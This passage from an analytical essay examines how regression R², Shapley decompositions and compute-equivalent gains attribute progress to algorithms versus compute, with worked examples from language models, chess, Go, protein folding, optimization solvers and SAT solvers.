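Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments. Weather forecasters, for example, run a calculation for twice as long to test whether doubling the computing power would help. Such experiments show that compute improves performance, but a regression on historical systems can still overstate the effect. The team behind the chess computer Deep Blue expected a gain of about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed. Using 200 instead of the regression's 242 lowers compute's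 share of the yearly gain in chess from 90% to 74%.

In protein folding, the historical regression uses the five methods for which the researchers could find compute figures after reviewing about 200 papers. Two of the five are versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which brought new methods as well as more compute. In an appendix, the researchers report results from one project, Rosetta@home, that gave its own method more compute. The coefficients for a tenfold increase are 0.003 to 0.008, which the accompanying text describes as 3% to 8%. The scale is apparently 0 to 1, so the gain would be 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 in the historical regression. Compute still explained 77% to 97% of the variance because little else changed between runs, and a factor can explain nearly all of the variance even when performance barely varies.

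The BP regression shows that R² can be high even where the equation implies no improvement. With compute held fixed, BP's drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the company used up the easier sites. BP's log compute grew by 0.23 a year, which adds about 10 points at 43 points per tenfold increase. The net effect is a decline of 4 points a year, so there is no improvement of which compute could have a meaningful share. The 85% describes only the variance left after removing the time trend. The estimates are also hard to believe over a long period, since they imply a decline of more than 80 points in two decades.

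### Comparing changes instead of levels

Two rising trends can produce a spurious correlation, so Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis with first differences, relating the change in performance between successive observations to the change in log compute. The constant captures any steady gain from other sources.

Differencing the Go data lowers the estimated gain from ten times more compute only from 246 to 209 Elo, but it halves R² from 49% to 24%. The share of variance explained falls because differencing removes the long-run trend, which had made up much of the variance.

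In first differences, the effect of compute on chess fell from 242 to 93 Elo and R² from 88% to 3%. An effect of 93 would mean that compute accounts for about 35% of the yearly improvement instead of 90%. However, the standard error is 55, so the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 200. The typical error of the predictions is 1,766 Elo, half the rating of the strongest program, which suggests that the differenced chess data are too noisy to determine how much compute contributed. For weather, the effect remained statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead. First differences can also understate the benefit of compute because, as Thompson and colleagues note, programmers may need time to exploit new hardware.

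### Dividing R² with Shapley values

When a regression has several variables, an analyst can measure how much R² rises as each one enters. The rise depends on the order if the variables are correlated. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, describe how to average these rises with the Shapley value. For compute and date, compute's part is

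$$\phi_c = \tfrac12\left[R^2_c + \left(R^2_{ct} - R^2_t\right)\right]$$

where the subscripts show which variables are in the regression.

Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen*, recommend using Shapley values to divide goodness of fit among variables because of the axioms they satisfy, and Owen values when the variables fall into groups. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, write that there is no unique way to assess a variable's importance, although much of the literature uses Shapley values.

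The Shapley axioms concern prediction and can't identify causes. Suppose that algorithms improve steadily and cause all of the progress, there is no noise, and the date explains 88% of the variance in log compute. The date alone then predicts performance perfectly, and compute alone has an R² of 0.88. The formula gives compute $\tfrac12(0.88 + 1 - 1)$, or 44% of the variance, although compute caused none of the progress. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because a variable that is only correlated with the cause still improves predictions when it is added to the regression first.

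### The division for language models

Mertens and colleagues applied the Shapley division to their regression of MMLU-Pro scores on compute, release period and developer. In the full sample of 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variance and shared progress explains a few percent, while 47% remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% and 36% remains unexplained. Mertens and colleagues attribute the higher compute share to excluding smaller developers, whose models vary for more idiosyncratic reasons. Across all their samples, including the larger and smaller halves of the major developers' models, shared progress explains 3% to 10% of the variance, developer effects explain 14% to 34%, and 32% to 47% remains unexplained.

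Shared progress explains a small share of the variance largely because compute varies so widely in the sample. The 1,321-fold gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles implies a variance of about 0.9 in log compute, if compute is roughly log-normal. Multiplying this by the square of the compute coefficient (0.789) gives a variance of 0.56 in predicted log-odds. The two later periods each add about 0.7 to the log-odds relative to the first. Even if half of the models came from the first period, which would maximise the variance from period effects, those effects would contribute a variance of only 0.12. If a tenth did, they would contribute 0.04. The estimated efficiency gain would be about 7.5-fold in both cases.

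When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by size, shared progress explained more of the variance because each half had a narrower range of compute. But the estimate of progress for the smaller models was lower, with a 1.7-fold gain by the last period compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. The middle period's effect for the smaller models was negative (−0.24). R² does not depend on the sign of an effect, so a period in which models became less efficient adds to the variance explained by "shared progress" just as an improvement would.

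### How compute can supply more than all of a gain

Mertens and colleagues also decompose the scores of the best models, which is closer to a share of progress. They report that compute's share of the top score rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's level of performance, so they depend on the baseline from which compute is counted. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about $10^{18}$ operations. A baseline of $10^{22}$ would give 52% and 81%.

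The gain between the two models doesn't depend on a starting point. In log-odds, compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between the two developers +0.3, and model-specific effects −1.3, for a total of 2.5 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). Compute's share is about 115%, which is more than the whole because the negative model-specific effects offset part of the other contributions. Changing only Llama 2 70B's compute to GPT-4.5's would have raised its predicted score from 30.2% to about 89%, above the 84.6% that GPT-4.5 achieved. Because the contributions add in log-odds, a Shapley division of the gain would give compute the same share.

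Shares become useless when the total gain is close to zero. Mertens and colleagues make the same calculation for the step from Flan-UL2 to the much smaller Minitron 4B, a gain of only 0.1 in log-odds. Compute contributed −1.4, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between developers +0.8. Compute's share of the gain would be about −1,400%, and shared progress's share about 700%. At the frontier, shared progress also contributed 0.7, but this was less than a third of the gain.

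### The frontier result depends on two compute estimates

Compute's contribution of 2.9 assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with $10^{27.6}$ operations, or about $4\times10^{27}$. Epoch AI estimates $6.4\times10^{25}$, about 60 times lower. With this estimate and the same regression coefficients, compute's contribution would fall to 1.5, or 59% of the gain, and the large negative model effect would disappear. This check is imperfect because Epoch AI labels its figure low-precision and infers compute from benchmark scores when developers disclose too little. Such an inference tends to remove any model-specific effect by construction.

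Evidence about hardware also points to a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 35% to 40% of their peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, training took between $10^{26}$ and $6\times10^{26}$ operations. Compute would then account for roughly 65% to 90% of the gain. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only $1.4\times10^{27}$ operations. Compute probably accounts for most of the gain, but the 115% is likely the result of an inflated estimate.

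Mertens and colleagues checked their result by excluding the models with outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. In this check, compute contributed +1.5, shared progress +0.7, developer effects −0.3 and model effects −0.7. These add up to 1.2, but the table lists a total of 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. Compute's share of these totals is 125%, 60% and 81%, respectively.

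The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also appears to be wrong. Mertens and colleagues use $10^{25.8}$ operations, which matches the $6ND$ formula with all 671 billion of the model's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). But the model is a mixture-of-experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Using that number gives about $10^{24.5}$. Compute's contribution would then be about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the 1.8 gain. This estimate is rough because correcting the data might also change the regression coefficients, but this check no longer supports the conclusion that compute dominates progress at the frontier.

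The result may also apply only to the period studied. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. It attributes this to new post-training methods, the kind used in the reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues excluded. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, compute's contribution would be negative and the other factors would account for more than 100% of the gain.

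### Where a variance share is useful

A variance share suits questions about differences among existing systems. If a regulator wants to use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, it matters how closely capability follows compute among the models on the market. Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether some companies have a lasting technical advantage, and the 14% to 34% of variance explained by developer effects is relevant evidence. The large unexplained share shows how poorly a model's compute, date and developer predict its score.

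Unexplained variance is an unreliable basis for ranking domains by algorithmic progress, because it depends on how much programs with similar compute differ in performance, and even on the units used to measure performance. With performance measured by Elo rating, the unexplained share is 51% in Go and 12% in chess. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the rating for the same programs, compute's R² rose from 49% to 63% in Go and fell from 88% to 80% in chess, which narrowed the gap between the games from 39 percentage points to 17.

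## Whether the methods rank domains in the same order

Compute-equivalent gains and Shapley shares can rank domains differently even when analysts calculate both without error. Suppose that performance in a domain depends only on the product of algorithm quality $A$ and compute $C$:

$$P = h(AC)$$

Here $h$ can be any increasing function. If quality rises from $A_0$ to $A_1$, the old algorithm needs $A_1/A_0$ times as much compute to match the new one, because the products of quality and compute are then equal. This ratio doesn't depend on $h$, so the compute-equivalent gain is the same whether performance is measured in Elo points, accuracy or log-odds.

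The Shapley value of algorithms, by contrast, is an average of two differences in performance:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[h(A_1C_0) - h(A_0C_0) + h(A_1C_1) - h(A_0C_1)\bigr]$$

It depends on $h$ and on both endpoints. For example, let algorithm quality improve 10-fold and compute grow 100-fold, starting from a product of 1:

| Performance measure | Gain from algorithms alone | Gain from compute alone | Joint gain | Algorithm share |
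|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm of the product | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| The product itself | 9 | 99 | 999 | 45% |
| Passing a test that needs a product of 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Passing a test that needs a product of 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The compute-equivalent gain is 10 in every row.

Subtracting compute's Shapley value from that of algorithms leaves $h(A_1C_0) - h(A_0C_1)$, so whichever factor grew by the larger multiple gets at least half the credit, whatever the measure. The two methods therefore can't contradict each other about which factor contributed more within a domain, but they can disagree about which domain owes a larger share of its gain to algorithms. If algorithms also improved 10-fold in a second domain but compute grew only 32-fold, algorithms would get 40% of the gain there on a logarithmic scale, compared with 33% in the first domain. Measuring the first domain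 by the product itself, while keeping the second on the logarithmic scale, would raise algorithms' share in the first to 45% and reverse the order.

### Converting a share into a rate

Using algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute removes the dependence on $h$. If algorithms grow at a logarithmic rate $g_A$ and compute at $g_C$, this share is $s = g_A/(g_A+g_C)$. Solving for the rate gives

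$$g_A = g_C\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A share of 50% means that algorithm quality doubled as often as compute did, whether that was every six months or every five years. Calculating the rate of algorithmic progress from a share therefore also requires the growth rate of compute.

If compute grew equally fast in every domain, a higher algorithmic share would always go with faster algorithmic progress, and the two rankings would match. They conflict when one domain has faster algorithmic progress than another but its compute growth is faster by an even larger ratio.

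The formula works for shares of a performance gain only if performance rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms 21.8% of the fall in perplexity between a 2012 recurrent network and Gopher. Combining that share with the 8.4-month doubling time would imply that compute grew 35-fold a year, or about $10^{14}$-fold over nine years. Their full equation gives a similar share with compute growth of only about $10^{10}$-fold, because it treats parameters and data separately.

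### Optimization solvers: a high share and a slow rate

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared two generations of commercial solvers on the same modern desktop processor. For each problem, they used the fastest solver of each generation. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. To measure hardware progress, they ran essentially unchanged code on the modern processor and on an old Pentium III, and found that the modern machine was about 20 times faster.

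On a logarithmic scale, these figures credit algorithms with 42% of the speedup in linear programming and 57% in mixed-integer programming. Over 20 years, they correspond to doubling times of about 6.3 and 3.5 years. Language-model algorithms supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute, with a doubling time of about 8 months. Mixed-integer solvers therefore rank above language models by share, although their algorithms improved about five times more slowly. (A solver speedup measures the time needed to solve a problem, whereas the language figure measures the compute needed to train a model, so they are different quantities.)

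Linear programming and language models have the same share, 42%, but their rates differ about tenfold. Solver hardware became 20 times faster in two decades, while the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold in nine years. Much of that growth came from higher spending, which the solver figure leaves out because it compares two desktop processors. If the analyst instead assumes that hardware speed doubles every two years in every domain, the shares are 74% for language, 36% for mixed-integer programming and 24% for linear programming, and they rank the domains in the same order as the rates do.

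The algorithm shares depend on the hardware test, but the rates don't, because Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on one machine. The modern processor ran about half as fast when other programs kept its remaining cores busy. Using a hardware factor of 10 instead of 20 would raise the algorithm shares to 49% and 63%.

Part of the algorithmic speedup also needed modern hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor threads, while the old ones ran on a single thread, except when two of them used one method for linear programs. The comparison therefore counts much of the benefit of parallel processing as an improvement in algorithms. A Shapley division would split that interaction between hardware and software, but it would need running times for the new solvers on the old machine. Koch and colleagues note that new parallel codes won't run on such hardware. Their study did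 not include new solvers on the old machine, although Erdil and Besiroglu say it did.

The old solvers failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems in one benchmark within a day, so the compute-equivalent gain on those problems is unknown. Counting each failure as if it had finished at the time limit gives an average speedup of 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125-fold. These speedups imply doubling times of 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 years and, combined with the 20-fold hardware gain, algorithm shares of 55%, 66% and 75%. Koch and colleagues reject such scores because an analyst can inflate them at will. Even the highest score implies slower progress in mixed-integer programming than the central estimates for language and vision.

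Algorithmic progress appears faster in estimates that include earlier decades. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold hardware speedup between 1993 and 2015. Algorithms' share is about 51%, close to the 57% from Koch and colleagues, but their doubling time is only 15 months. Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 13 months over 21 years.

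The choice of period can't fully explain the faster rate. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Lodi that found a 68-fold speedup between 1991 and 2007, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Doubling every 13 months would have produced a speedup of about 28,000-fold over the same 16 years. The 1991 solver finished only 15% of Lodi's problems within the 30,000-second time limit, so the measured speedup probably leaves out much of the improvement.

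*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup since the early 2000s, including hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude. The 1,000-fold total from Koch and colleagues is at the bottom of that range. The 2026 paper also describes growing use of graphics processors, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020, for linear programs. Future estimates of the hardware and algorithm shares will depend on whether analysts credit those gains to the chips or to the algorithms redesigned for them.

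### Satisfiability solvers: all four combinations

For satisfiability (SAT) solvers, researchers have run the combination missing from the optimization study. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems:

| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
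|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

Applying the Shapley formula to the averages gives software 55% of the gain and hardware 45%. For the combined results in the last two rows, it gives each factor exactly half. The interaction accounts for 51% of the gain in the averages and 33% in the combined results.

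If performance depends only on $AC$, the tie at 124 means that $A_1C_0$ equals $A_0C_1$, so algorithms improved by the same factor as hardware, whatever the shape of $h$. If the hardware was about 20 times faster, as it was for optimization solvers, the algorithms also became about 20 times better in 20 years, doubling every 4.6 years. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found slower progress in the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011, where performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, or doubled every 5 to 14 years, although retrospective surveys showed faster improvement. SAT therefore ranks above language by algorithms' share of effective-compute growth but far below it by rate.

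An even division can hide how little either factor achieved alone. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, from 2019, solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Upgrading only the hardware added 3 problems and upgrading only the software added 4, but upgrading both added 122. The Shapley value assigns 50.4% of this gain to software, although almost all of the gain came from combining the two upgrades.

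Erdil and Besiroglu cite the solver studies to support the view that algorithms and hardware have mattered about equally across computing. The similar shares are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because when two factors work mainly in combination, the equal-split rule pushes their shares towards 50% regardless of how fast each improved. Similar shares across domains can therefore reflect large interactions as well as similar progress.

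### Chess: estimates from a third to three-quarters

Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) studies chess engines with clock speed held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he found hardware about twice as important as software, which gives software a share of about a third. Grace found that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She found the evidence consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain, but called the estimates very noisy.

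The regression by Thompson and colleagues credits compute with about 90% of the yearly Elo gain, but this doesn't contradict Adamczewski. Because the regression has no time trend, it also credits compute with about 88% of any steady software gain. If hardware really supplied two-thirds of the improvement, the regression would be expected to credit compute with

$$0.67 + 0.88\times0.33 = 96\%$$

Thompson and colleagues also counted faster code as more compute, whereas Adamczewski's fixed clock speed leaves that gain with software.

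Software's share is higher in a more recent comparison. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the 2013 and 2021 versions of the leading chess engine Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while affordable processors became about 8 times faster. Software therefore doubled effective compute every 19 months and accounted for 63% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

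In the same test, an 8-fold increase in compute raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the engine's own tests. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* divides 189 by each of these gaps and concludes that compute explains 30% to 50% of progress. But if the gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, as the 32-fold figure implies, they contain only the software gain, and the hardware gain has to be added to get the total. Compute's share would then be 23% to 33% and software's 67% to 77%, assuming the hardware and software gains don't interact.

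Different rates of hardware growth could explain part of the gap between this result and Adamczewski's. Processors in the Stockfish comparison took about 32 months to double in speed. Slower hardware growth raises software's share even if software progress stays the same.

Measured software progress also depends on the test computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two tests. One measures how little compute a new engine needs to match an old engine's original strength, which captures improvement at the task programmers designed the old engine for. The other measures how much compute an old engine needs to match a new one at modern strength. This also includes adaptation to faster machines, so it should usually show more software progress.

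### The domains side by side

The table combines published estimates with shares and doubling times calculated from published figures. For solvers and chess, effective compute means hardware speed multiplied by the software gain.

| Domain and period | Doubling time in years | Algorithms' share of effective-compute growth | Algorithms' share of performance gain | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
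| Language models, 2012–2023 | 0.70 (0.38 to 1.19) | 42% | 5% to 41% | Ho and colleagues, regression and Shapley values |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 0.75 (0.30 to 2.12) | – | 25% to 71% | Erdil and Besiroglu, regression and Shapley values |
| Mixed-integer solvers, 1991–2015 | 1.2 | 51% | – | *The Discrete Dantzig Selector*, cited speedups |
| Chess, 2013–2021 | 1.6 | 63% | 67% to 77% | *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, engine tests |
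| Chess, longer history | – | – | about 33% | Adamczewski, fixed clock speed |
| Mixed-integer solvers, about 2001–2020 | 3.5 | 57% | – | Koch and colleagues, timed runs |
| SAT solvers, 1999–2019 | 4.6, if hardware became 20 times faster | 50% | 50% to 55% | Fichte and colleagues, all four combinations |
| Linear solvers, about 2001–2020 | 6.3 | 42% | – | Koch and colleagues, timed runs |

Language and vision rank first by doubling time, and linear programming ranks last. But recent chess ranks first by share of effective-compute growth, and language ties with linear programming for last. Epoch AI concludes that language algorithms improved faster than those in other software domains but contributed less to performance than compute scaling did.

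Language and vision have indistinguishable rates, but their Shapley shares are further apart. The median algorithm share is 35% across the eleven pairs of vision models and 17% across the twelve pairs of language models in the preprint. Only two language pairs have a higher share than the lowest vision pair. With the later language estimate of 6.1 months, language would rank slightly ahead of vision by rate but still behind it by share.

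Even within vision, where the fitted rate of algorithmic progress is constant, faster growth in the other inputs can lower the algorithm share. That share is 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 but 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. If accuracy rose linearly with log effective compute, these shares would imply that compute grew about 1.8-fold a year in the earlier step and 12-fold a year in the later one. These growth rates are rough because the accuracy curve bends.

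Each row comes from a separate study, so differences in method could account for some of the differences between domains. Ho and colleagues compare many domains, but only by doubling time. Grace covers six domains but gives a yearly improvement for some and hardware's share of progress for others. A cleaner test would measure old and new methods at old and new levels of compute in every domain, over the same period, and calculate both the compute-equivalent gain and the Shapley share from the results.

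### Two benchmarks that agree

The methods are more likely to rank two tasks in the same order when both have the same history of compute growth. Mertens and colleagues applied their regression to mostly the same language models on two tests, MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times more on MATH Level 5. Compute accounted for 88% of the latest top model's score on MMLU-Pro and 73% on MATH Level 5. Mathematics therefore had more algorithmic progress, and compute played a smaller role in it.

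The 88% and 73% are shares of a score, not of the improvement over time, so shares of the growth in effective compute give a closer comparison. If frontier compute grew 5,000-fold for both tests, shared progress accounted for 19% of the growth in effective compute on MMLU-Pro and 22% on MATH Level 5. If frontier compute grew only 80-fold, as Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 implies, the shares would be 31% and 35%. The order stays the same because any error in compute growth affects both tests equally.

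This agreement follows partly from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the methods would agree across domains where compute grew at different rates. The difference in progress between the tests may be due to chance. With the compute coefficient held fixed, the 95% interval for the gain on MMLU-Pro runs from about 3.6-fold to 16-fold, which includes the estimate for mathematics. If the difference is real, it may be because some developers targeted mathematics, as Mertens and colleagues suggest. They found that models from the same period and developer also varied more in mathematics, with a 186-fold efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro.

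### How scale can reorder the domains

The invariance argument fails if an algorithm's gain depends on compute, because no single number then describes its quality. Suppose that new algorithms in domain X give a 10-fold compute-equivalent gain at every scale. In domain Y, they give a 2-fold gain at the starting level of compute, and the gain rises as compute to the power of 0.2. If performance is the negative logarithm of the removable loss, the results are:

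| Growth in compute | Gain in X | Gain in Y at final compute | Shapley share in X | Shapley share in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold | 10 | 8 | 25% | 15% |
| Million-fold | 10 | 32 | 14% | 12% |
| Billion-fold | 10 | 126 | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The two measures rank X and Y in the same order after thousand-fold growth, when X leads, and after billion-fold growth, when Y leads. They disagree after million-fold growth. Y then has the larger compute-equivalent gain but the smaller Shapley share, because the Shapley value averages Y's large gain at the final scale with its small gain at the starting scale.

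A regression could rank the domains in either order, depending on its compute coefficient. After million-fold growth, the estimated gain in Y could range from 1.8-fold to 32-fold, compared with 10-fold in X.

The language estimates from Gundlach and colleagues show a similar reversal. They put progress from 2012 to 2023 at about 20-fold for models trained with $10^{16}$ operations, a doubling about every 2.5 years, and 3,360-fold at the compute of notable 2023 models, a doubling about every 11 months. Recent chess software doubled effective compute every 1.6 years, faster than small language models but more slowly than large ones. The order by share also changes, because if hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithms supply 44% of the gain for small language models, 56% for chess and 68% for large language models. The large-scale figures depend on extrapolation from small experiments,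 so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

Problem difficulty has a similar effect in optimization. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Bixby and colleagues that compared a 1997 mixed-integer solver with its 2002 successor. The average speedup was 12-fold across all problems but 528-fold on those that had taken the old solver more than 27 hours. Speed doubled about every 17 months on the full set and every 7 months on the hard problems, and the 7-month figure would put mixed-integer programming level with language models. Selection probably inflates the 528-fold speedup. Running times can vary greatly with trivial changes such as the order of the constraints, so a set of problems chosen because the old solver was slow will include some on which it was slow only by chance.

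The SAT experiment shows that faster hardware can change which algorithm is better. On the 1999 computer, Grasp solved 73 problems, while siege, a solver from 2003, solved 37. On the 2019 computer, siege solved 93 and Grasp solved 76. MapleSat19 went from last among the three new solvers on the old computer to first on the new one. These reversals could not happen if performance depended only on the product of algorithm quality and compute.
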